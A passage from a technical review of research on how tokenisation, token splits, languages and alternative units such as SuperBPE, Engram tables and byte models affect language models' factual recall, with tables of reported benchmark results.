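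Yan and Jia scored only the first token of each answer. If a model lists Los Angeles, their results cover how it arrives at "Los" but not how it arrives at "Angeles".

Moving from one answer to the next may work quite differently from moving from one token of a name to the next. Paris and Lyon are separate facts that a model can give in either order, while the tokens of a name have a fixed order and often predict each other. After "Moz", a model can write "art" because the name appeared many times in its training data, without using the question again or having stored a plan. This would also explain why most of the uncertainty in an answer is at its first token. Only names whose first tokens have several likely continuations, such as those beginning with "San", require the model to use more information about the subject.

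Suppression probably doesn't carry over to tokens within an answer at all. It helps in a list because items shouldn't repeat, but tokens within an answer often do. A model that writes digits separately needs three nines in a row for 1999. Even in a list, if the model has already named San Francisco, lowering the score of "San" would also make San Diego less likely. Yan and Jia's measurements track only first tokens, so they can't distinguish suppressing a token from suppressing a whole answer.

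The repeated use of the subject is more likely to carry over, because the subject's vectors remain available however many tokens the model has written. Years are the best place to look for this repeated use, since each digit can depend on the person. Piskorz and colleagues could use probes to estimate a number before the model wrote its first digit, which suggests that the model has some information about the number in advance. But in the models trained on invented biographies, the year depended on the month and day already being in the text.

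A version of the Golden Gate Bridge and Balboa Park test could settle this for real people. If one person was born in 1902 and another in 1908, a model that tokenises each digit separately writes the same first three tokens for both years. A researcher could swap the vectors at the end of the two names, or the vectors at the earlier digits, and see which swap changes the last digit.

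## The same fact under other token splits and in other languages

Models with different tokenisers also differ in their training, so a gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of the token split. A cleaner test keeps the model and the wording of the question fixed and changes only how the text is split into tokens, using splits that the tokeniser never produces.

### Re-splitting the question

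In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three instruction-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 20 sets of questions. In one version, they broke the canonical tokens into smaller vocabulary entries, choosing at random among all possible splits. In the other, they made every character a separate token. The table shows results for two sets that mainly test recall: WikidataQA, where the model completes factual statements, and TriviaQA. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

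| Model | Questions | Correct with the canonical split | Random split | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | WikidataQA | 81.2% | −7.6 | −9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WikidataQA | 78.6% | −12.4 | −18.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | WikidataQA | 73.2% | −28.8 | −32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 70.0% | −1.0 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 76.6% | −9.8 | −13.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 70.0% | −22.2 | −34.8 |

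Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models keep more of their accuracy when the token split changes, because the three models rank in the same order on overall accuracy and on how much of it they keep. But on TriviaQA, Qwen and OLMo 2 were equally accurate with the canonical split, and OLMo 2 lost 22 times as many points as Qwen with the random one. The models seem to differ less in the facts they store than in how well they process unfamiliar tokens.

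Accuracy also fell as the splits became finer. This fits the evidence on detokenisation, since models take more layers to join a word that is split into more pieces. But the program re-split the whole question, so the drop may not come from splitting the names. When Kaplan and colleagues split only the country names, each into two pieces, Llama 2's accuracy on capitals fell by just 7 points.

The random splits are also limited to subdividing canonical tokens, so 177|6 can become 1|7|7|6 but never 1|776. The test therefore measures the effect of adding token boundaries, but not of moving them. Qwen2.5 already gives each digit its own token, so the splits didn't change the years in its questions.

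Moving token boundaries can greatly change a model's accuracy in arithmetic. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers in threes from the right, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. This agrees with Singh and Strouse's results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though Zheng and colleagues changed only the tokenisation and added no commas to the text. Nobody has shown a similar gain for factual recall.

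The models generally wrote their answers in ordinary tokens even when the question was split into single characters. The losses in the table therefore reflect difficulty reading the question, and the test doesn't show what would happen if a model had to write "Seattle" in unusual tokens.

### Where the tolerance comes from

All the models in the table had gone through instruction training. Zheng and colleagues found that models without it produce nonsense when they receive text as single characters. When asked for a recipe, one began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of the words these models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came from the first stage of instruction training, in which a model learns from example requests and responses.

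To find out what in that stage matters, the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on several versions of the same examples. With the usual markers between request and response, 79% of the words it wrote were common English words. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also preserved the tolerance. Without any markers, the share fell to 7%. It was only 18% when the researchers cut a single text in two and labelled the halves as request and response. The model apparently has to learn that a response is a separate text whose style can differ from the request's.

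Zheng and colleagues propose that models understand the re-split words but take them for misspellings, which a model without instruction training then imitates. When asked to repeat a word split into single characters, Llama 3.1 8B was right 90.8% of the time before instruction training and 92.0% after it, so it recognised the words. In a second test, the model had to say which of two words was misspelt, given a real misspelling in ordinary tokens and a correct word in single characters. It was right 48.2% of the time before instruction training and 55.8% after it, and guessing would give 50%. Scores near 50% are expected if the model takes both words for misspellings, but also if it is simply bad at spotting misspellings, so this test is weaker evidence.

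This matters for recall experiments on models without instruction training, such as GPT-2 and GPT-J. If such a model fails on a fact when the token split changes, it may have retrieved the fact and then garbled the answer. Zheng and colleagues compared the training stages only on general requests, so it is unknown how often this happens with facts.

A new split seems more likely to retrieve the same fact when the model's internal vectors stay close to those for the canonical split (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, *The Tokens Remember*, 2026). Similarly, Busigin and Pinter found that closer vectors for single words led to the same next-word predictions much more often. Edits to a model's stored facts may also fail to carry over to other splits.

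### Prompts that end inside a token

Researchers re-split questions on purpose. An ordinary prompt can also produce an unusual split if it stops partway through a token, because the end of the prompt forces a token boundary there.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that ends in "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. The tokeniser splits "processin" into process|in, whereas "processing" is a single token. The low probability therefore fits the training data, in which process|in was never followed by "g".

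Giving the model less text can make the right continuation more likely. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 1B gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005 after "Hello wor". After "Hello" alone, it gives "world" a probability of 0.03, 60 times as high. A single space can have an even larger effect. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns "one" a probability of 0.98 after a prompt that ends in "the". Adding a space after "the" lowers the probability to 0.0000005, because the usual token for "one" in mid-sentence begins with that space.

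The same thing should happen with years. "Karl Popper was born in 19" is a normal prompt for Llama 2, which receives digits one at a time. But Llama 3 splits 1902 into 190|2, so the prompt ends inside a token, and in Llama 3's training text a separate "19" was almost never followed by another digit. An experimenter who reused Llama 2's birth-year prompts on Llama 3 could mistake this effect for a failure of recall. Ending a prompt inside a token may also explain part of the loss that Sok and colleagues saw when they supplied only an answer's first letter.

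Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, show how to correct the probabilities without retraining the model. Ordinary software considers only one token sequence for the prompt, the one that stops exactly where the prompt does. The correction considers every canonical sequence that begins with the prompt's characters, including those whose last token runs past the end. If $C(x)$ is the set of these sequences for the text $x$, cut off after the token that reaches the end of $x$, then

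$$P(x) = \sum_{t \in C(x)} P(t), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(xc)}{P(x)}$$

where $c$ is the next character, or more precisely the next byte, and $xc$ is the text with $c$ added.

The example below applies this to a prompt that ends in "born in 19", for a model that groups digits in threes from the left. The probabilities are invented, and the example omits the separate token for the space.

| Token after "born in" | Probability | Next character after "19" | Corrected probability |
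|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0.54 | 0 | 67.5% |
| 191 | 0.18 | 1 | 22.5% |
| 192 | 0.06 | 2 | 7.5% |
| 19 | 0.02 | not a digit | 2.5% |

These four tokens have a total probability of 0.80. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens that don't begin with "19", which the prompt rules out, so the correction divides each of the four probabilities by 0.80. Without the correction, the model receives "19" as a finished token and predicts as if the last row were the only possibility.

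The set $C(x)$ could be enormous for a long prompt, but nearly all its members share the same tokens until close to the end. Hayase and colleagues use this to limit the extra computation. On average, their method added only 0.72 tokens to the 23.5 the model would have processed anyway. Both methods ignore non-canonical sequences, to which a trained model gives very little probability.

An older fix, called token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate it again, requiring the new text to match what was removed. This is simpler, but removing one token is not always enough.

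Xu and colleagues measured how serious the problem is by asking models to copy a sentence and giving them the start of the copy. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word endings fall inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. Qwen3 32B continued the copy correctly 15.4% of the time when the supplied text ended at one of these word endings, but 93.9% of the time when the researchers moved the end back to the nearest token boundary. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned more thoroughly which token sequences never occur. With Hayase and colleagues' method, Qwen3 32B got every copy right. Token healing reached 99.1% accuracy in Chinese but 83.2% in German, where compound words cause the same problem.

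Copying requires no stored facts, so these failures come from the token boundary alone. They are easy to avoid in most English use. English tokens usually include the space before a word, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space ends at a token boundary. In a chat, special markers create a boundary between the question and the answer.

When a prompt ends at a token boundary, the correction hardly affects recall. Phan and colleagues tested three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, and predicting by bytes instead of tokens changed their scores by at most 0.3 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 points on NQ, another set of factual questions.

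Predicting byte by byte also changes greedy decoding, because tokens that start with the same character pool their probabilities. In the earlier example of 1918, 1921, 1923 and 1925, a model that chose one character at a time would write a year in the 1920s even with the three vocabularies that otherwise led to 1918. The nearly unchanged TriviaQA scores suggest that such changes are uncommon, or that they correct about as many answers as they make wrong.

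### An early benchmark in 23 languages

Asking the same question in another language changes its tokens too, but it also changes how much relevant text the model has seen. A language with little training text tends to have both more tokens per word and fewer facts for the model to learn from.

*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of multilingual recall that included multi-token answers. Earlier tests had mostly used single-token answers, although more than 75% of the facts in the underlying database, Wikidata, involve multi-token names. The researchers wrote fill-in-the-blank sentences for 46 relations in 23 languages, from English to Yoruba and Ilokano, with up to 1,000 facts per relation.

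One study tested models like BERT, which need the number of hidden tokens to be set in advance. It therefore tried each answer length, up to five or ten tokens depending on the language, and kept the answer with the highest confidence. Accuracy stayed below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in some languages with little training text.

With the simplest way of filling the blanks, multilingual BERT got 22.4% of single-token answers and 5.6% of multi-token answers right in English. In Chinese, it got 9.6% and 2.2%. Telling the models the correct number of tokens produced an average relative gain in accuracy of 75%, so much of the difficulty with multi-token answers came from choosing their length. Models that generate text from left to right don't have to choose a length in advance, so this finding is mainly of historical interest.

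Tokenisation alone does not explain the gap between short and long answers, because single-token answers tend to be well-known names, and a model's training data probably contains more facts about them.

Of the facts that multilingual BERT recalled in at least one language, it recalled about half in only one. Even English and Dutch, the most similar pair, shared just 34% of their correct answers. The model recalled only 3% of the facts in more than five languages, and in most of those the answer was part of the subject's name. When asked in English who develops Tencent QQ, a Chinese messaging program, it answered "QQ", but in Chinese it correctly named Tencent. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the company being mentioned more often in Chinese text.

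### Which steps of recall are shared

A model that can recall a fact in two languages might use the same mechanism for both or a separate one for each. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) investigates this in three newer models. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) write from left to right, like GPT-2, while mT5 processes the question with one network and writes the answer with another.

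Much of the account based on English also held in other languages. In all three models and in every language tested, information about the subject reached the final position mainly in the later layers. Causal tracing found a strong effect at the subject's last token in EuroLLM and mT5. In XGLM, early MLP layers lacked the expected effect at that token, even in English. MLP layers also did more to extract the answer in XGLM and EuroLLM than in GPT-2, where attention does most of the extraction.

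To find where language comes in, Fierro and colleagues took the vector at the final position of an English prompt and put it into a prompt in another language, at the same layer. These two examples show the results that distinguish the steps in XGLM and EuroLLM:

| English prompt that supplies the vector | Spanish prompt that receives it | Answer | What the vector carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (the official language of France is) | París, in Spanish | the relation, but not yet the language |
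| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (the capital of Germany is) | Berlin, in English | the language as well, but not yet the answer |

Vectors from earlier layers produced the first kind of result, and vectors from later layers produced the second. The model therefore determines the relation first, then the language of the answer, and then the answer. This adds a step to the order that Agarwal found in English, where the relation affects the output before the entity does. In mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same time, so the researchers couldn't separate them.

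The second example also matters for tokenisation, because an English vector can extract the right answer from a subject written in another language, including Russian and Arabic, where the name has entirely different tokens. By that stage, the subject's representation must be similar enough across languages for the same vector to work on it. Anthropic's finding that some features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to a person's name in many languages is consistent with this.

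This common route is compatible with the low overlap in X-FACTR, because Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models answered correctly. A model could still fail in one language if it doesn't connect the local spelling of a name with the common representation, or if it finds the answer but can't write it in that language. The study also covers only the first token of each answer, so it would miss errors later in a long name.

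The number of usable facts also varied greatly. For EuroLLM, there were 2,332 in English, 1,790 in Arabic and 308 in Korean. The researchers left out Japanese, which had only 42. These counts are a poor measure of what the model knows, because for XGLM and EuroLLM the researchers could use only sentences that end with the answer, and such sentences are less natural in languages that put the verb last.

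### How much of the language gap comes from tokens

One result from X-FACTR suggests that a model can recall a fact but fail to write the answer in the language of the question. Jiang and colleagues trained multilingual BERT further on Greek and English sentences, some with names swapped into the other language, and compared it with a version trained further on ordinary sentences. On Greek questions, the swaps lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 9.3% when only Greek answers counted, but raised it from 12.7% to 18.4% when English answers also counted. Asked in Greek which field category theory belongs to, the model answered "mathematics" in English.

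Jiang and colleagues think English answers are easier because the model has seen more English text. English words also tend to have fewer tokens, which would make them easier for this kind of model to fill in. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and the training also encouraged the model to mix languages.

Shared spelling could also affect recall across languages. "Bloomberg" is the same string in English and Spanish, so a model can use the same tokens for it in both. A Greek or Russian spelling has different tokens, and the model has to learn that they refer to the same company. The best results in X-FACTR were for Indo-European languages in the Latin script, which fits this explanation, but those languages also had the most training text. A better test would compare equally frequent names within one language, some that keep their Latin spelling and some that don't.

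Zheng and colleagues ran a small test in Chinese using their method, which avoids the problem of unequal training text. Splitting questions into single characters lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 77.8% to 74.2% on a test of general knowledge and from 78.8% to 76.8% on mathematics. Accuracy on comparable English tests fell by 7.3 and 8.5 points. But many Chinese tokens are only one or two characters long, so the split changed less than it did in English.

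Re-splitting tests can't measure the whole effect of tokenisation on a language. They give a trained model splits it has never seen, whereas the many short tokens of a Russian sentence are familiar to a model trained on Russian, so in this respect the tests probably exaggerate the harm. They also miss any effect on learning. A model trained with a name split into six tokens may learn fewer facts about it than one trained with the name split into two. Sok and colleagues' first-token cue also helped more in some languages than in others, and token length explained only part of that difference.

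The errors at the end of a prompt are the clearest effect of tokenisation, because changing how software reads out the probabilities removes them without changing the model's weights. Tokenisation also causes the losses from re-splitting a question, though these depend heavily on how the model was trained. It plausibly contributes to the gap between languages too, but by an unknown amount. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to train several models on the same multilingual text with different tokenisers and then ask all of them for the same facts.

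## Models with other units: larger vocabularies, phrase lookup and bytes

Changing the units and training the model again is a stronger test than re-splitting a question. Developers have done this in several ways, but mostly to make models more efficient or better overall, and their average scores can hide changes in factual recall.

### Entries that a model rarely or never writes

A string is usually more probable if it has its own vocabulary entry, but only if the model saw that entry often in training. Developers sometimes build a tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another, which leaves some entries almost unused. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these entries. The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", an online username that has its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary.

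When a vocabulary entry is never the correct next token, training pushes its row of the unembedding matrix in the same direction as the rows of other unused entries, which gives it a very low logit. If the model has a separate embedding matrix, the entry's row there often stays close to zero. Land and Bartolo ranked entries by these signs and tested the 2% with the strongest signs, using repetitive prompts that would make a model very likely to write the entry if it were an ordinary token. They counted an entry as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

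Under-trained entries typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, which uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different text. They confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset. Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as " TheNitrome", which is rarely used because it normally merges into " TheNitromeFan".

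A model probably handles a name with such an entry worse than one split into familiar pieces. But most of the examples are usernames, bits of code and word fragments, so these entries can't explain many failures on ordinary factual questions.

An entry can also be impossible to write for a geometric reason. Its logit is the dot product of its unembedding row with the model's final vector $x$ (some models also add a constant). Suppose these vectors had only two numbers and the vocabulary had four cities:

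| Token | Row | Logit for x = (3, 1) | Logit for x = (−2, 2) | Logit for x = (−1, −2) | Logit for x = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 0) | 6 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Rome | (−1, 2) | −1 | 6 | −3 | −1 |
| Oslo | (−1, −2) | −5 | −2 | 5 | −1 |
| Bern | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The point for Bern lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Its row is half of Paris's plus a quarter each of Rome's and Oslo's, so its logit is always the same weighted average of their logits. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so greedy decoding can never produce "Bern", although random sampling still can. Even when $x$ points in exactly Bern's direction, as in the last column, Paris scores higher.

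For an entry in a real model to be impossible to output, its row would have to lie inside the shape formed by all the other rows, in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and that rarely happens. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) tested 7 language models and 143 translation models. For each entry, the researchers searched for a vector that would give it the highest score, and used an exact method when the search failed. They found impossible entries in 13 translation models and in none of the language models, and these entries were mostly rare and noisy. The models are old, but the result gives little reason to think geometry is why a model can't name a city.

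### Tokens that cross spaces

Ordinary tokenisers don't merge across spaces, so "Space Needle" can't become one token however often it occurs. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction partway through building the vocabulary. Its best version learns 180,000 entries in the usual way, then another 20,000 with merges across spaces allowed. The sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." takes 13 tokens with an ordinary tokeniser and 7 with SuperBPE.

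They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, 200,000 vocabulary entries and the same amount of computation. The SuperBPE model scored 4.0 points higher on average over 30 tasks, but questions that require a written factual answer showed almost no gain:

| Task | Ordinary tokeniser | SuperBPE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (written answer) | 60.6% | 61.3% | +0.7 |
| WikidataQA (written answer) | 69.7% | 70.9% | +1.2 |
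| Jeopardy (written answer) | 42.1% | 41.8% | −0.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 36.5% | 44.7% | +8.2 |
| OpenbookQA (multiple choice) | 33.2% | 54.4% | +21.2 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 39.8% | 43.8% | +4.0 |

Of the three written tests, only WikidataQA showed a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of the average gain came from multiple-choice tasks, which improved by 9.7 points on average, while the other 18 tasks improved by about 0.3. This may be because the SuperBPE model became better at the multiple-choice format without storing many more facts.

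The small gains in recall also make sense given the kinds of tokens SuperBPE adds. The most common were phrases such as "case of", "on the" and "for a living", so SuperBPE may change how the words around names are tokenised more than how the names themselves are.

Even these small gains may not come from the tokens. A model with longer tokens uses less computation on the same text, so Liu and colleagues trained the SuperBPE model for 41% more steps to match the original's computation. Each training sequence covered about the same amount of text, so the model saw roughly 41% more text. They also trained an 11-billion-parameter SuperBPE model that matched the original in text and computation, but it had 39% more parameters. Such comparisons always leave something unequal unless the two tokenisers produce about the same number of tokens. Comparing digits grouped from the left with digits grouped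 from the right would meet that condition, because 177|6 and 1|776 are both two tokens.

SuperBPE mainly improves efficiency. The 8-billion-parameter model uses 27% less computation to process a given amount of text. One drawback is that a prompt ending with a complete word can now end partway through a token. If "of the" is one token, a prompt ending in "of" makes "the" less likely to follow, just as "processin" made "g" less likely.

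### A vector for each entity

An earlier project, E-BERT (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), gave BERT vectors for people, places and other entities. These came from Wikipedia2Vec, a separate program that learns vectors for both words and entities from Wikipedia. The researchers fitted a linear map from Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors to BERT's input vectors for the same words, then used it to convert the entity vectors. BERT could then receive one vector for an entity in addition to, or instead of, the pieces of its name, without being trained again.

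E-BERT answered factual questions better than BERT and depended less on how names were spelt. BERT tended, for example, to guess that a person with an Italian-sounding name spoke Italian. But E-BERT's entity vectors contained knowledge that Wikipedia2Vec had learned from Wikipedia, so the improvement doesn't show how much BERT's accuracy had suffered from having to combine the pieces of a name. The method also needs another program to work out which entity a name refers to, and it can't help with entities that have no vector.

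### Looking up short sequences of tokens

DeepSeek's Engram module gives a transformer something similar without a list of entities. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that ordinary models waste their early layers rebuilding familiar names. They reproduce an example of a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at the last token first represents the country Wales, then by layer 4 the title "Princess of Wales", and only at layer 6 Diana herself.

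At each position, Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as separate sequences to look up vectors in large tables. It first merges variants such as "Apple" and " apple". There are too many possible sequences for each to have its own row, so Engram assigns rows by hashing, and unrelated sequences can share a row. It uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, so two sequences are unlikely to share all their rows.

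The retrieved vector $e$ doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so the model compares it with the current vector $h$ before adding it. Leaving out some details, the update is

$$h' = h + \alpha W_V e, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and $\sigma$ turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ can be close to 0.

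"Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" lead to different rows, so the table could supply something like the multi-token embeddings that the Google DeepMind team proposed. But the table covers only short sequences. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", if each word is one token, the last three tokens are "Princess of Wales", so attention still has to bring in "Diana".

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative MLPs and uses only a few for each token. Their Engram model replaced some of these MLPs with tables containing 5.7 billion parameters. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third model had larger tables and 39.5 billion parameters in total.

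| Task | No table | 5.7-billion-parameter tables | 18.5-billion-parameter tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| TriviaQA in Chinese | 74.8% | 76.3% | 77.9% |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (mostly reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

At equal size, recall improved by at most 1.9 points and reasoning by 5.0. A better memory for facts would not produce this pattern by itself. Cheng and colleagues think the tables take over work from the early layers, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Two results support this explanation. At the last token of names, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without tables, though similar vectors don't prove that the layers do the same work. In smaller models, a single table worked best at layer 2 and helped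 less in deeper layers.

When the researchers switched the tables off in the trained model, it kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. They conclude that the tables are the main store of factual knowledge. But the rest of the model had learned to depend on the tables to identify names, so it could fail without them even if the facts were in the MLPs, much as Llama 2 failed on capitals when Kaplan and colleagues removed the signal for the country's name. The comparison between models of equal size is better evidence of what the tables add, and it shows a small gain in recall.

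Engram's practical advantage is that the tokens alone determine which table rows the model needs, so the computer can fetch them in advance from ordinary memory. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed the models tested by at most 2.8%. With the total number of parameters fixed, the models did best when tables held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive at any one token, and larger shares made results worse.

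Larger models now use the technique. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in such tables. The tables cover sequences of up to four tokens, long enough for a name like Piet|ro|Men|nea. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar table for Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Models that read bytes

A model can also process text as bytes, without a tokeniser. But an average token is about four bytes long, so a plain transformer would need about four times as many steps to process the same text.

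*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduces computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small model estimates how uncertain each next byte is, and a new patch starts where the uncertainty is high. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer processes the vectors, and a small decoder outputs the bytes. The encoder also looks up sequences of three to eight bytes in tables, which is a form of phrase lookup.

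In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is one patch and the "e" starts another that runs to the end of the name. The large transformer therefore takes more steps near the start of the name, where most of the uncertainty is, and few for the predictable rest. The decoder still chooses each byte in a patch separately, whereas choosing a token fixes all of its letters at once.

Pagnoni and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter version of the byte model with a token model that used the Llama 3 design and was trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. The byte model averaged 61.1% over seven tasks and the token model 60.0%. On MMLU, the byte model scored slightly lower, at 57.4% against 58.1%. None of the seven tasks requires the model to write a factual answer from memory. The clearest gain was in spelling, where the byte model got 99.9% right and the token model 1.1%.

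In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used transformers without patches. Byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers ran the token models' layers four times, the token models closed most of the gap in prediction and did better at answering questions. So the byte models' advantage in general performance seems to come mainly from the extra computation.

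The byte models also seem to form units of their own, so a model without a tokeniser still needs detokenisation. When one byte model copied a string of words without spaces, its middle layers attended mostly to positions near the ends of words, as if those positions held the whole word. The researchers could also replace groups of about four bytes with their averages in seven of the later layers of a 28-layer model and lose little performance, while the same change badly damaged a token model.

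Some researchers convert existing models to bytes instead of training new ones. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B lost about 21 points on MMLU when converted to bytes, even after training to imitate the original. *Bolmo* (2025) claims that its converted models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, match or surpass the best token models of their size. Bolmo's architecture was designed for conversion, so Llama's loss may be due more to the conversion method than to bytes.

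### Same text, different units

The most closely matched comparison of units that includes a test of factual recall is small. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained one model with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and another that groups every four bytes into a patch. Both have about 350 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. Tokens averaged about 3.4 bytes, so the large network in each model took a similar number of steps, and training computation differed by about 2%.

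The token model got 16.5% right on fact200, a test of factual recall, and the byte model got 7.0%. If the test has 200 questions, as its name suggests, those scores are 33 and 14 correct answers. After the same amount of further training on a character test, the byte model did better, scoring 53.7% against the token model's 40.0%.

Fixed patches could make names especially hard to learn. "Space Needle" might become Spac|e Ne|edle in one sentence and start at a different point within a patch in another, whereas a tokeniser usually splits a name the same way each time. The Byte Latent Transformer partly avoids this problem by placing patch boundaries according to its uncertainty about the next byte. Maliyawala and Lisal's result is therefore weak evidence against byte models in general. They also trained each model only once, and the two models use different decoders and different methods of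 initialising embeddings.

| Comparison | Parameters | Training computation | Training text | Change in written factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperBPE, 8 billion | equal | equal | about 41% more | −0.3 to +1.2 points |
| Engram, 27 billion | equal | equal | equal | +0.2 to +1.9 points |
| Byte Latent Transformer, 8 billion | about equal | equal | about equal | not among the seven tasks |
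| Fixed byte patches, 350 million | 4.7% more | about 2% more | equal | −9.5 points |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tokenisation. The Engram comparison has the best controls, but both of its models use the same tokeniser, so it tests a new way of reading token sequences without changing the tokens the model outputs. The byte models replace the tokeniser but also need different networks.

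Studies that vary only the tokeniser avoid that problem but can introduce others. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that one study linking shorter token sequences to better performance also varied vocabulary size. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) compares 15 tokenisers, each with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. Scores on a grammar test ranged from 72.5% to 83.9%, so the choice of tokeniser can matter considerably. However, a grammar test doesn't measure whether a model can recall a name or a date.
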